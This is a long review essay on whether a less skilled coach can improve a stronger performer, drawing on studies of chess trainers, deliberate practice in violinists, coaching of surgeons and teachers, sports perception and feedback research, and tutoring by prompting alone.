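In *The role of deliberate practice in chess expertise*, Charness, Tuffiash and colleagues (2005) surveyed two large samples of ordinary tournament players about their training. Players with more formal instruction had higher ratings, but serious solitary study was the strongest predictor of skill.

Burgoyne, Nye and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Domain-Specific Experience on Chess Skill*, reanalyzed those data for the 377 players with a recorded peak rating. Peak rating correlated at 0.58 with hours of serious study, 0.38 with years of private lessons and 0.30 with years of group lessons. They then combined study, tournament play and the number of chess books owned into a measure of serious activity, and private and group lessons into a measure of instruction. In a model that also included the age at which players became serious, a one-standard-deviation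 increase in activity was associated with a rating about 166 points higher, compared with about 51 points for the same increase in instruction.

Lessons might still make a player's own study more productive, as Ericsson and Charness suggested in 1994. If so, extra study should go with a bigger increase in rating among players who have had more lessons. Burgoyne and colleagues found no sign of this. But the typical player in their data had taken at most about a year and a half of private lessons, and nobody had recorded how good the teachers were, so we can't infer much from this result about working with someone like Dvoretsky for decades.

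The estimate for coaching looks larger in Argentina. *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess* (Gobet and Campitelli, 2007) reports questionnaire data from 104 players, from weak amateurs to grandmasters. About 81% had been coached at some point, including all 13 grandmasters and International Masters. Among players with the same amount of practice with others, those who had ever been coached were rated 168 points higher (95% confidence interval 79 to 257). By the Elo formula, a player with that advantage should average 0.72 points per game.

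Coached players also tended to be younger and to have joined a chess club earlier in life, and an early start may help for other reasons. When Gobet and Campitelli also allowed for age, starting ages, books and solitary study, the rating difference fell to 138 points, with an interval from 21 to 254. Campitelli and Gobet's *The Role of Practice in Chess* used different predictors and split the same players at age 40. Having had a coach did not significantly predict rating in either group, although smaller groups make any effect harder to detect. The number of chess books a player owned did predict rating in both groups, even though an author never sees the reader play. This doesn't show that books work better than coaches, because strong players presumably buy more books.

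The quality of coaching may matter more than whether a player has had any. *The meta-analyses of deliberate practice underestimate the effect size* (Debatin, Hopp and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 178 German-speaking tournament players about how much they practiced and how their chess ratings had changed over a year. Players also scored, from 1 to 5, how much high-quality, individualized training they received. The link between practice and improvement was more than three times as strong among players whose training score was one standard deviation above average as among players with an average score.

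There are reasons to doubt that figure. It depends on one question, which covers help from clubs and chess partners as well as coaches. Players who had improved may have remembered their training more favorably. The equation also implies that for players one standard deviation below average in training quality, more practice went with a falling rating. It is hard to believe that poor practice usually makes people worse, even if it may waste their time. A straight-line model may be exaggerating the difference at both ends.

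None of these studies recorded the coach's own rating. The Argentine players in the sample had an average rating of 1991, and most players at that level can find a stronger teacher. So the coaches were probably better than their pupils, and the figures don't measure how much a weaker coach helps.

### How far to trust the famous cases

The best evidence for Dvoretsky's coaching is his record with juniors. He pointed out to Shah and Mokal that the Soviet Union had produced only three world junior champions in about 20 years before he prepared three more in four years: Valery Chekhov in 1975, Yusupov in 1977 and Dolmatov in 1978. But he mentions in his memoir that the championship took place only every two years until the early 1970s, so the fair comparison is three titles in roughly ten championships against three in four. If each Soviet entrant had a 30% chance of winning, Soviet entrants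 would win at least three of four championships by luck about 8% of the time. The record is still impressive, but we hear about Dvoretsky partly because those pupils won.

Dvoretsky's pupils were unusually promising when he began training them. He first met Yusupov in 1972, at a training session for a youth team, and Yusupov also studied at the school run by former world champion Mikhail Botvinnik. Dvoretsky also didn't take every gifted pupil equally far. He considered Dreev the most talented because Dreev became a master at 13, two years younger than Kasparov had been. Dreev became a very strong grandmaster but never ranked as high as Yusupov, which Dvoretsky blames on the Soviet system and Dreev's circumstances.

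The Polgár family is an exception, because the parents didn't pick their pupils for talent. László and Klara Polgár, two Hungarian educators, set out to show the power of education by homeschooling their three daughters, who began playing chess with them when very young (Ericsson, Prietula and Cokely, 2007). Judit Polgár started intensive practice at four and became a grandmaster at 15, according to Gobet and Campitelli. Her success is harder to explain as a case of coaches attracting a prodigy, although the three sisters also share genes, and a similar project that failed might never have become famous. The parents were surely stronger than a four-year-old at first, but they could provide an early start and many hours of practice however well they played themselves.

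The trainers in these stories are also weak only compared with their pupils. An average player from the Argentine sample would score about one point in twelve games against Grabinsky at his peak, and one in about 25 against Dvoretsky. The trainers' success shows that someone a little below the top can help people at the top, but not that an ordinary club player could.

### Trainers with engines

For much of his career, Dvoretsky had no personal computer. Players had to analyze positions themselves and kept the results in notebooks and on index cards. Dvoretsky had to prepare carefully before he could safely tell a strong pupil that an answer was wrong. Today the best chess engines, which are programs that find and evaluate moves, play far better than any human. A trainer of any strength can use one to check an answer in seconds and easily weed out faulty exercises.

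Pupils have the same engines as their trainers, so a trainer who only passes on engine evaluations adds nothing. A list of mistakes doesn't explain why the player keeps making them. An engine would have shown at once that Anand's move was losing, but Dvoretsky was concerned with the habit of moving too quickly. Trainers can now spend less time finding the best move and more time on the player's habits and on choosing exercises to change them.

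There is little good evidence on how much engines have improved coaching. Argentine players who used computer databases of games had higher ratings than those who didn't (a correlation of 0.33), while the use of chess programs had almost no link with rating (0.11). But the questionnaire asked about playing against programs, not about using them to check analysis. Gobet and Campitelli also note that players have been reaching high levels faster, with Sergey Karjakin becoming a grandmaster at 12. They suggest databases, more tournaments and rising intelligence as possible reasons.

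Engines may make one part of the trainer's job harder. Dvoretsky wanted pupils to struggle with a position before they learned the answer, and an impatient pupil like Dolmatov can now look it up instead. But the pupil still has to find the moves alone at the board, except in freestyle chess, where people may use engines during play.

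## Practice research and coaching for qualified professionals

Dvoretsky chose exercises to suit each pupil's weaknesses, and the pupil did the work. According to a well-known theory in psychology, this kind of deliberate practice is the main reason some people become much better than others at music, sport or chess. If so, a coach might help a stronger performer a great deal just by choosing what they practice.

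### The Berlin violinists

Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, studied thirty violin students at a music academy in West Berlin. Professors had named ten as possible international soloists. Another ten were good students from the same department. The last ten came from the music education department, which had lower admission standards, and were most likely to become teachers.

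The students estimated how many hours a week they had practiced alone in each year since they took up the violin. They also kept a diary for a week and rated how much different activities improve a violinist's playing. Practicing alone scored 9.8 out of 10 on average, just above taking lessons (9.6). Playing alone for fun, which an observer could hardly tell from practice, scored 5.7.

By their own recollection, the best violinists had practiced alone for an average of 7,410 hours by age 18, the good ones for 5,301 and the future teachers for 3,420. In their diaries, the best and the good students both recorded about 24 hours of solitary practice a week, compared with about 9 for the future teachers, so the gap between best and good appears only in the remembered hours. Those memories may not be very accurate, since the students overstated even their current practice by about five hours a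 week, apparently because they reported what they aimed to do.

Ericsson and colleagues concluded that differences in practice largely account for differences in ultimate performance. They argue that ordinary experience contributes much less because people tend to rely on methods they already know when they are performing or working. In a three-hour game, a baseball batter may get only one or two pitches that test a particular weakness, but could face several hundred pitches in a practice session of the same length.

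### Why the teacher need not be the better player

In the theory of deliberate practice, the teacher diagnoses the student's errors, gives feedback, sets exercises to do between lessons and decides when to move on to harder ones. Ericsson and Harwell (2019) explain in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* that the teacher has to judge what the student could improve before the next lesson and know an exercise that works for that problem. The student has to imagine the sound to aim for, hear how each attempt falls short of it, and try again.

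A violin teacher can hear a flaw and know an exercise for it without being able to play the passage. It seems to follow that the teacher may be the weaker player, though Ericsson and colleagues don't say so. Teachers can also use exercises that others have developed over centuries, so they don't need to have discovered the remedy through their own playing.

Some of Ericsson's earliest research is a clearer example. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, describe a college student who could at first remember about 7 random digits, and could remember 79 after more than 200 hours of training. The researchers presumably couldn't remember nearly that many themselves. They provided the task, feedback and schedule, and the student found an effective method. Another student only repeated the digits to himself and hardly improved, so the schedule and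 feedback were not enough without a good method. Once researchers knew which methods worked, they could teach them to other people, who also reached exceptional levels.

A teacher can only pass on methods that someone has already found. Ericsson and colleagues describe a final stage in which performers go beyond their teachers' knowledge and contribute something new, which they say nobody can teach directly. Below that stage, the choice of teacher may still matter a great deal. Pianists who reached international level had gone to great lengths to find the best teachers. The best piano teacher may not be the best pianist, but the elite chess players whose biographies Ericsson and colleagues examined had mostly learned from more advanced players.

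### How much practice explains

In *Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions* (2014), Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald combined the results of 88 studies. They counted as deliberate practice any structured activity created to improve performance, whether a teacher or the performer had designed it. According to their corrected figures, practice explained 14% of the variance in performance overall, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.37. It explained 24% in games, 23% in music, 20% in sports, 5% in education and 1% in the professions.

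A coach can learn little from the 1% figure about whether a particular surgeon or teacher would improve with practice, or by how much. Hambrick and colleagues point out that everyone might improve with training even if the people who trained most were no better than the rest, because people start at different levels and learn at different speeds. The same caution applies to a later analysis in which practice explained only 1% of the variance in performance among elite athletes. Correlations tend to be small in a group whose members differ so little in ability.

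Ericsson and Harwell also object to what the 2014 analysis counted as practice. Some of the studies counted the hours that nursing students spent in lectures and seminars. For one study of athletes, the analysis combined all the recorded activities, including watching the sport on television. The state-level athletes had watched nearly twice as much of it on television as the international athletes, but had received only an eighth as much individual instruction from a coach.

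Ericsson (2016) cites two sports studies in which hours of individual training led by a coach correlated at 0.87 and 0.92 with the athletes' level. These correlations are very high, but they may reflect who gets a personal coach more than how much coaching helps. An athlete who makes the national team will probably get more individual attention than one who doesn't.

When Ericsson and Harwell reanalyzed the 88 studies, they kept only results for individual practice aimed at improving a reliably measured skill. That left 14 results, none from the professions. Practice now explained 29% of the variance in performance. They then adjusted for measurement error by dividing this figure by 0.6, their estimate of the reliability of people's reports of practice, and by 0.8, their estimate for the performance measures, which gave 61%.

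The adjustment depends heavily on the 0.6 reliability figure. Hambrick and colleagues had earlier assumed 0.8 for reports of practice, partly because a paper Ericsson co-wrote had reported reliabilities of at least 0.8. Using 0.8 for both would lower the 61% to about 46%. Practice clearly matters on any of these figures, but the claim that it explains most of the difference between people depends on a guess about how accurately they remember their practice.

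The two sides also disagree about whether a teacher must design the practice. According to Hambrick and colleagues, Ericsson rejected 87 of the 88 studies for not meeting his criteria, including some he had earlier cited as evidence for deliberate practice. Ericsson (2020), in *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, replies that the criteria were in the 1993 paper all along. That paper does describe deliberate practice as work that a teacher designs, but its interviews with the violinists covered all the practice they did alone, whoever had designed it. If only practice designed by a teacher counts, the 1993 study, the best known on deliberate practice, didn't measure it either.

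### Practice with and without a teacher's design

Macnamara and Maitra (2019) measured both kinds of practice in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, which repeated the Berlin study with 39 violin students in Cleveland, 13 in each group. The interviewers didn't know which group a student belonged to, and the students didn't know there were groups.

| Average hours by age 18 | Best | Good | Less accomplished |
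|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, practice alone | 7,410 | 5,301 | 3,420 |
| Cleveland, practice alone | 8,224 | 9,844 | 4,558 |
| Cleveland, practice designed by a teacher | 6,251 | 6,821 | 2,799 |

In Cleveland, the good violinists had practiced more than the best, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Solitary practice explained 26% of the variance, and teacher-designed practice explained 23%. The students also considered teacher-designed practice slightly less relevant to improving than solitary practice. Ericsson and Harwell found a similar result in their own reanalysis. Practice guided by a coach had a correlation of 0.56 with performance, compared with 0.51 for practice without such guidance, and the difference was not significant.

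Every violinist in the Cleveland study had had at least three teachers, whose lessons must have strongly influenced what the violinists chose to practice alone. The study therefore doesn't show that teachers add nothing.

Correlations also don't measure how much an hour of practice improves students. Suppose an hour of practice improves students twice as much if a teacher designed it. The students who practice the most will tend to be the best, both among those who do only teacher-designed practice and among those who do only their own. The correlation between hours and skill could be identical in the two groups, even though students in the first group improve twice as much per hour.

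To measure the teacher's contribution, researchers would have to randomly assign students to practice with or without a teacher. They would also have to vary how well the teachers play to find out whether that matters. Neither study of violinists reports how well the teachers played.

### Coaching surgeons

Experienced workers often perform well below their limits. Ericsson and colleagues describe typesetters with about ten years' experience who improved by 58% to 97% over 20 weeks when a bonus rewarded better work. The bonus gave them no information about typesetting, so professionals who improve with a coach may simply be trying harder.

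Gawande (2011), in *Personal Best*, describes reaching a plateau after eight years as a surgeon. He asked Robert Osteen, a retired surgeon he had trained with, to watch him operate. According to Harvard School of Public Health's *Should health professionals have coaches?*, Gawande was surprised that Osteen had a notebook full of suggestions. One was to reposition his elbow during a particular maneuver, and another was where to stand for the best light on the operating site.

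Osteen no longer operated, so he resembles a retired champion more than a coach who was never as good as his pupil. But much of his advantage probably came from being free to watch. A surgeon concentrating on the patient can easily miss the position of his own elbow. A less accomplished surgeon might also have noticed the elbow, though perhaps without knowing whether its position mattered. Gawande's account describes one person's experience, with no comparison.

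*Impact of an AI-based laparoscopic cholecystectomy coaching program on the surgical performance* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports a small randomized trial with surgeons learning to remove gallbladders by keyhole surgery. Most were residents, doctors still in specialist training. Of 22 surgeons from ten hospitals, 18 finished the trial, nine in each group, and each performed five operations. After each operation, surgeons in the coaching group had a 30-minute online session with a much more experienced surgeon, who used a computer-generated report on the video of the operation. The others spent the time studying surgical videos or textbooks.

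| | Coached | Self-taught |
|---|---|---|
| Median performance score, first operation | 31 | 34 |
| Median performance score, fifth operation | 40 | 38 |
| Reached the safety standard, first operation | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Reached the safety standard, fifth operation | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Adverse events, fifth operation | 15 | 16 |

The coached surgeons finished with a significantly higher performance score, but only by two points, and Wu and colleagues had planned the trial around an improvement of five. The coached group's larger gain may also be partly luck, since its members happened to start lower and had more room to improve. By the end, adverse events, mostly bleeding, were about equally common in both groups.

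The difference in the safety standard is much larger. Before cutting anything, a surgeon is supposed to expose the area well enough to be sure which structures lead to the gallbladder, since cutting the bile duct by mistake can do permanent harm. Wu and colleagues cite research suggesting that surgeons can get this view in about 90% of operations, but in their earlier analysis of recordings, surgeons got it in only about 4%. Many surgeons therefore seem able to get this view but don't.

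This suggests the coaching was at least partly elicitation, although the coached surgeons said they understood the standard better afterwards. A weaker coach could remind a surgeon to get the view before cutting, and so could a checklist. The computer's reports also scored each operation on this standard, and the self-taught surgeons never saw those reports. The trial therefore can't separate what the senior surgeon contributed from what the reports would have achieved alone.

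Other programs have coached surgeons who had already finished their training. In *Improving surgical excellence* (Granchi, Reid and colleagues, 2022), a senior surgeon joined consultant surgeons in watching videos of their outpatient appointments and helped them identify their strengths and weaknesses. *Learning as a Surgeon is Lifelong* (Thompson, 2023) discusses a similar study by Ting and colleagues, in which four coaches worked with three surgeons each. The coaches all had at least 15 years' experience as surgeons and had recently taken a course in coaching. After the coaching, patients talked for a significantly larger share of their appointments.

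These coaches had at least as much surgical experience as their colleagues, but that is a poor guide to how well they talked to patients. Some may well have been worse at it than the people they coached. Also, a patient who talks for longer doesn't necessarily get better care.

### Coaching teachers

Researchers have tested coaching far more thoroughly in schools. In *The Effect of Teacher Coaching on Instruction and Achievement*, Kraft, Blazar and Hogan (2018) combined the results of 60 causal studies, many of them on coaching for reading and writing instruction. Coaching improved teachers' instruction by an average of 0.49 standard deviations, which would move a teacher from the 50th percentile to about the 69th. Their students' achievement rose by 0.18 standard deviations, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 57th.

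The effect on students is the better test of whether the teachers improved. Coaches encourage particular ways of teaching, and a classroom observer may credit a teacher for adopting them even if the students learn no more. A gain of 0.18 is still worthwhile if it applies to a whole class, and is direct evidence that coaching can help people who already do the job for a living.

The average gains in larger programs were only a fraction of those in small trials. One possible reason is that large programs have to hire many more coaches and can't be as selective. If that is the reason, the coach's skill matters, though it might be skill at coaching rather than at teaching children. But small trials may also attract keener teachers and get closer supervision from the program's designers, and small trials with disappointing results may be less likely to be published.

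Kraft and colleagues treat coaches as experts in instruction, so most were presumably at least as good at teaching as the people they coached. Their results therefore don't show that weaker coaches help, and none of the surgical studies varied the coach's ability either. The gallbladder trial would be easy to adapt to test this. Some surgeons could discuss the computer's reports with a senior colleague, some with a colleague slightly less skilled than themselves, and some could read the reports alone. If all three groups reached the safety standard equally often, we could attribute the improvement to the reports rather than the coaching.

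## What an observer can see and correct in sport

A tennis coach who corrects a pupil's serve has to see the serve, notice that something is wrong, remember the serve, work out the cause and say something that helps. A coach who never served as well as the pupil might do some of these steps well and others badly. Researchers in sport have tested several of the steps separately, often with observers who can't perform the skill themselves.

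### Predicting free throws from film

Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues (2008), in *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players*, tested whether people who only watch basketball can predict whether a shot will go in as well as people who play. They filmed a professional taking free throws, which are unopposed shots from a fixed line, and used six that went in and six that missed. They stopped each film at ten points, from 426 to 1,623 milliseconds after it began. The ball left the player's hand at 781 milliseconds, so viewers of the shorter clips had to judge from his body alone. After each clip, viewers answered "in", "out" or "I don't know".

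Each of the three groups had ten men. The elite players came from the Italian professional league. The expert watchers were five coaches and five sports journalists, who watched basketball for about eight hours a week, roughly as long as the players trained. The coaches had stopped playing an average of 9.4 years earlier. The novices were students who had never played.

| | Elite players | Coaches and journalists | Novices |
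|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 66.7% | 43.8% | 40.4% |
| Wrong | 3.8% | 16.9% | 10.2% |
| "I don't know" | 29.5% | 39.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct when they made a prediction | 95% | 72% | 80% |
| Clip length after which correct answers outnumbered "I don't know" | 568 ms | 710 ms | 781 ms |

The players could often tell where the ball was going before it left the shooter's hand. The coaches and journalists had an average of 17 years' experience with the game, but they were no more accurate overall than novices who had never played, and they were wrong about four times as often as the players. The novices tended to wait until they could see the ball in flight. The coaches and journalists were more willing to answer early, but they could not read the shooter's body well enough to get those answers right.

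In a second experiment, Aglioti and colleagues applied magnetic pulses to the part of the brain that controls movement and measured how strongly muscles in the hand and forearm responded. In the players, a muscle that moves the little finger responded more strongly to misses than to successful shots, but only in clips that ended as the ball left the hand. At that moment, the angle of the shooter's little finger was the only measured difference between the two kinds of shot. The watchers' muscles also responded to basketball films, but the response did not differ between misses and successful shots.

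Aglioti and colleagues conclude that "seeing without doing is not enough to achieve excellence". Players who read shots unusually well may also be more likely to turn professional, in which case practice would explain only part of their advantage. But *Kicking in or kicking out?* (2023) similarly found that rugby players' skill at kicking, and not their experience of watching kicks, predicted how accurately they judged a kick's outcome.

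This is a problem for a coach who needs to read a movement as it happens, but coaches don't usually have to predict a shot. They can wait to see whether it goes in. They need to know what the player did differently, and they can watch many attempts before they say anything. Harrison and colleagues describe a meta-analysis by Mann and colleagues in which athletes' advantage over non-athletes was largest in tests of anticipation. Very few of the studies it covered tested whether people could detect a difference between movements.

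### Noticing that something has changed

*Does perceptual or motor experience influence the perception of global and joint-specific …* (Giblin, Farrow and colleagues, 2016) gave tennis coaches a test much closer to their job. Participants watched pairs of serves by the same player and judged whether the second differed from the first. The groups were 11 expert coaches without a high-level playing career, 10 expert coaches who had once ranked in the world's top 500, 10 novice coaches, and 10 nationally ranked junior players who had never coached.

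All four groups did about equally well. On ordinary video they noticed between 66% and 73% of the real changes, and reported a change in 17% to 27% of the pairs that were identical. The researchers then told them which part of the serve to watch:

- Everyone found it easy to see when the server had tossed the ball further to one side.
- Expert coaches without a high-level playing career were better than novice coaches and players at seeing how far the server bent his knees. When the difference was 4.7 degrees, they also beat the coaches who had been top-500 players.
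- No group could reliably see changes in how far he turned his trunk, even though expert coaches pay a lot of attention to the trunk when they analyze a serve.

So having played at a high level gave coaches no advantage in this test. That may be one reason former stars have such a mixed record as head coaches, although a head coach does much more than watch technique. With only about ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small advantage. The participants' confidence did not predict their accuracy on any of the three parts of the serve, and it was usually too high.

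An observer who notices that a serve has changed still has to judge whether it is better or worse. Gymnastics judges have to decide how good a movement is. Heinen, Vinken and Velentzas (2012), in *Judging Performance in Gymnastics*, compared 23 licensed judges who had never been able to do a handspring on the vault with 23 sports students who could do one but had never judged. Both groups scored the same 20 vaults on a scale from 0 to 8. The students' scores were about one point lower on average, but the two groups ranked the vaults in nearly the same order (correlation 0.87).

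The judges and students may have reached similar rankings in different ways. The judges' scores followed specific measurements, such as the gymnast's speed at takeoff and the angle of her body when her hands touched the vault. The students' scores were more closely related to how much the whole movement resembled a model vault. With only 20 vaults and nine measurements, that difference is uncertain.

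Heinen and colleagues conclude that experience of doing the vault is as useful for judging it as experience of watching it. Their experiment had no group that was new to both doing and watching the vault, and everyone saw three vaults with typical scores before starting. Complete beginners might have ranked the vaults nearly as well after the same introduction. Judges who can do a skill themselves may still have an advantage with other movements. Giblin and colleagues cite a study by Pizzera in which such judges were better at perceiving joint angles on the balance beam.

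### Remembering what happened

A coach who waits until half-time to comment has to remember what happened. In 1986 Franks and Miller showed physical education students one half of an international football match and asked them 30 questions about it. They answered 42% correctly, and the instructions they were given about how to watch made no significant difference.

In *Eyewitness Recollection of Sport Coaches*, Laird and Waters (2008) showed eight qualified Scottish coaches 45 minutes of a match between Hibernian and Hearts, then gave them the same kind of questionnaire. The coaches answered 59.2% of the questions correctly.

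| Questions about | Students | Qualified coaches |
|---|---|---|
| Shots | 55% | 95% |
| Passing | 27% | 70% |
| Set pieces, such as free kicks | 71% | 60% |
| Goalkeeper's contact with the ball | 33% | 60% |
| Crosses | 32% | 37.5% |
| Possession | 35% | 32.5% |
| All questions | 42% | 59.2% |

Laird and Waters attribute the coaches' higher score to their greater familiarity with football. They may be right, but the two groups watched different matches, and one match may have been easier to remember. Among the coaches, more experience didn't seem to help. The three with only a year's experience averaged 71%, and the other five averaged 52%. Eight people are too few to conclude that experience makes memory worse.

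The coaches made these errors even though they had read the questions beforehand and could take notes during the match. They remembered nearly every shot but only about a third of what they were asked about possession. A coach who relies on memory may therefore spend half-time discussing a missed shot and overlook how the team keeps losing the ball in midfield.

Coaches don't remember their own comments very well either. *Sports Coaches’ Knowledge and Beliefs About the Provision, Reception, and Evaluation of Verbal Feedback* (2020) describes a study that asked rowing coaches about their feedback an hour after training. They overestimated by 5% to 40% how closely it followed recommended patterns. They thought they had asked more questions and given fewer exact instructions than they had. In another study, the highest correlation between what coaches and athletes recalled of the coach's feedback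 was 0.26.

### Finding the cause

A coach can notice a real difference and still correct the wrong thing. Aglioti and colleagues measured the filmed free throws and found that the shooter straightened his knees earlier in the misses than in the successful shots. Later in the movement, his wrist was less extended in the misses, and when the ball left his hand, only the angle of his little finger differed. A coach who noticed the finger might tell him to change it when the problem had started at the knees. The knee difference might not have caused the misses either, since the measurements come from 12 throws by one man.

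Coaches may also infer a movement from an effect that is easier to see. Giblin and colleagues suggest that the expert coaches may have judged the server's knee bend partly from how high his racket met the ball, because bending the knees further lets a player push up harder. A coach can learn that connection without being able to serve well. But such inferences can be wrong. The coaches may have guessed how much the server had turned his trunk from how far forward he landed, which might explain why they were least accurate about the largest changes.

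A coach can test a suspected cause of missed shots by asking the player to change one thing at a time and counting how many shots go in. This takes time and honest record-keeping, but the coach doesn't need to be able to shoot. Testing is harder when the cause is a habit of thought, as in chess, where Dvoretsky believed his own playing strength helped him work out why a pupil had gone wrong. AI critics that flag errors in a stronger model's answers may likewise spot a mistake without knowing what caused it.

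### What an outside view adds

An observer can help a better athlete partly by watching from a different position. A tennis player can't see her own serve from behind. She also has to concentrate on the ball, the opponent and the score, while her coach can spend ten minutes watching only her feet. Gawande's coach had the same advantage in the operating room.

Skilled performers may also be poor judges of their own mistakes. *The Effect of Judgement Bias on Cue Utilization for Shot Prediction in Basketball Athletes* describes earlier experiments in which players were good at predicting their own successful shots, but experts' predictions for their own misses were even less accurate than those of novices. This suggests that the experts were biased toward predicting that the ball would go in, which would make them right more often about successful shots and wrong more often about misses. A less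 skilled observer without that bias could give the player useful information.

Observers also have biases. People watching football can believe they saw one player touch another when the film never showed any contact. *Seeing the unseen?* studied this illusion in players, novices and FIFA referees, and warns that it could lead to an undeserved red card. A video replay can often correct the mistake, but a second person who has the same illusion can't.

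Records help a coach notice slow changes. A player may not feel that her ball toss has drifted a few centimeters over three months, but a coach who measures it every week will see the trend. Dvoretsky's index cards served a similar purpose. Keeping such records well depends much more on diligence than on athletic skill.

Video and sensors now do much of this work. A phone on a tripod lets a player see her serve from behind and replay it. In the tennis study, ten laboratory cameras tracked 80 markers on the server's body 500 times a second and measured changes in trunk rotation that none of the coaches could see reliably. As with chess engines, a coach who only reports what the machine can show adds little. But a player can't tell from a full set of joint angles alone which ones matter or what to practice next. Two good serves may differ in dozens of measurements, and most of those differences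 may be harmless.

### How correct feedback can do harm

An observer can give feedback on the outcome of an attempt, for example that the ball landed 20 centimeters long, or on the movement, for example that the elbow dropped. Researchers call the first knowledge of results and the second knowledge of performance. Athletes can often see the outcome themselves, so an observer usually has more to add about the movement.

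Even accurate feedback of either kind can hinder learning. According to the guidance hypothesis, constant feedback improves performance during practice but makes it worse later, when the learner has to perform without it. *It Pays to Go Off-Track* explains that learners can come to depend on the feedback and ignore other information, such as how the movement feels. They then don't learn to detect their own errors. For instance, a golfer whose coach comments on every swing may never learn to feel the difference between a good swing and a bad one.

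*Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning* (2024) supports part of this idea. Four groups practiced a balance task with feedback on 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of their attempts. Only the 67% group improved, both in the test after practice and in a later retention test. The groups did not differ in their performance on another balance task.

The guidance hypothesis explains why constant feedback might lead to worse retention, but not why feedback on a third of attempts also failed to help, perhaps because too little information is as bad as too much. In *More Feedback Is Better than Less* (2016), people learned to coordinate their arm joints in an unfamiliar way, guided by sound. Those given constant feedback remembered the movement better than those given it half the time, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

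Beginners may need frequent feedback on a new movement because they don't yet know how it should feel. Skilled athletes can already feel much of what they are doing, so constant comments may give them less new information and distract them more. If so, coaches of strong performers should comment less often, though neither of these experiments tested experts. One way is bandwidth feedback, in which the coach comments only when an error exceeds a certain size. *Benefits of Bandwidth Feedback in Learning a Complex Gymnastic Skill* (2013) supports this approach. Bandwidth feedback also becomes rarer as the performer improves, without the coach having to plan it.

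Feedback has mixed effects outside sport too. In *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), Kluger and DeNisi combined 607 effects based on 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 66th. But more than a third of the interventions lowered performance, and Kluger and DeNisi found that chance variation in small studies could not explain the pattern.

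In a later summary, Kluger and DeNisi write that telling people about their successes and telling them about their failures had similar effects on average, so a coach can't avoid the risk of making an athlete worse just by being positive. The average effect of feedback is also weak evidence that a particular coach's feedback helps, since a method that works well for one athlete may make another worse. The safest course is to measure the athlete's performance some time after the comments have stopped, as researchers did in the experiments on guidance.

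### Pat Summitt's practices

*Effective Coaching in Action* (Becker and Wrisberg, 2008) describes how Pat Summitt coached the University of Tennessee women's basketball team during six practices in the 2004–05 season. Summitt had won more games than any other coach in the top division of American college basketball. The researchers filmed the practices, with a wireless microphone on Summitt, and classified 3,296 coaching actions in 504 minutes, or about one every nine seconds.

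Instruction made up 48% of the actions, praise 14.5%, calls for more effort 10.7% and scolding 6.9%. A typical instruction was to screen (block a defender's path) before moving into position near the basket. Thirty years earlier, half of the 2,326 recorded comments by John Wooden, another famous college coach, were also instruction.

Summitt rarely showed her players what to do. She demonstrated correct or incorrect technique in 88 actions, less than 3% of the total, and physically moved a player's body only twice. At 52 she presumably could no longer play as well as her players, who were 18 to 22, but most of her coaching didn't require her to. She still had to know what they should be doing, and we can't tell from the counts how much of that knowledge came from playing.

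Although there was a coaching action every nine seconds, individual players received a comment of their own only about once every three to five minutes, so they probably made many attempts in between. More than half of the actions addressed the team or a small group, and 28% of the instruction came before the players acted. This seems different from the constant feedback that, according to the guidance hypothesis, harms learning.

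Becker and Wrisberg found no significant difference in how much instruction and praise Summitt gave the five players she rated highest and the five she rated lowest. The best players on one of the country's best teams were still getting regular instruction. Becker and Wrisberg had expected her to give more instruction and praise to the players she rated highest, as many coaches do.

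## Prompting without giving the answer, from tutoring to language models

Nearly half of Pat Summitt's coaching actions were instructions to players. A weaker coach may have few instructions to give, but can still ask the performer to explain or reconsider a decision. If these questions work as well as instruction, a coach needs much less skill at the task.

### Tutors who could only prompt

Chi, Siler and colleagues (2001), in *Learning from human tutoring*, tested this by taking away most of what tutors normally do. Their 11 tutors were nursing and biology students who knew the human circulatory system but had never tutored. Each spent about 1.8 hours with one eighth-grader on a textbook passage of 86 sentences. In the first study, the tutors taught however they liked. A week later, each tutor took a new pupil, and the researchers asked them not to explain anything or say whether an answer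 was right, but to use a list of open-ended prompts instead, such as "What's going on here?"

The tutors mostly complied. Their explanations fell from an average of 327 statements per session to 7, and their feedback from 94 to 44. The pupils talked much more, making 375 statements instead of 206.

Before and after the tutoring, pupils defined 21 terms and drew the path of blood through the body. Afterwards they also answered 70 questions of four kinds.

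| | Tutors taught freely | Tutors only prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the passage answers directly | 64% | 65% |
| Questions that combine several sentences | 45% | 46% |
| Questions that need a correct picture of the whole system | 35% | 33% |
| Everyday health questions | 31% | 41% |
| Definitions, before | 13% | 22% |
| Definitions, after | 46% | 45% |
| Pupils with a fully correct picture of the circulation, after | 8 of 11 | 7 of 11 |

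None of the differences between the two groups on the 70 questions was significant. The prompted pupils scored higher on the health questions, such as why people feel dizzy when they stand up suddenly, even though the tutors who taught freely had talked a lot about health. But with 11 pupils in each group, a gap of ten points can easily be luck, and the study could also have missed a real disadvantage of prompting. For instance, the prompted pupils improved by roughly ten points less on the definitions, though they had started nine points higher.

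Chi and colleagues think the prompted pupils learned by building the knowledge themselves as they restated sentences, connected them and drew conclusions. The tutors' explanations were of limited use. Tutors often began explaining as soon as a new sentence came up, before the pupil had shown any confusion, and pupils who heard more explanations did better only on the easier questions.

Still, pupils do learn answers when somebody tells them. Chi and colleagues found that tutors who taught freely gave nine pupils the answers to some test questions. Those pupils earned 75% of the available points on those questions, while pupils whom the same tutors prompted earned 44%. The prompted group must have made up the difference on questions that no tutor had answered.

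Prompting seems to depend heavily on the pupil's own ability. Among prompted pupils, reading ability correlated with learning at 0.65 to 0.86 across the four kinds of question. Among unprompted pupils, it had no significant correlation with learning on any of the four. This is encouraging for someone who coaches a strong performer, because the method relies mostly on the performer's ability.

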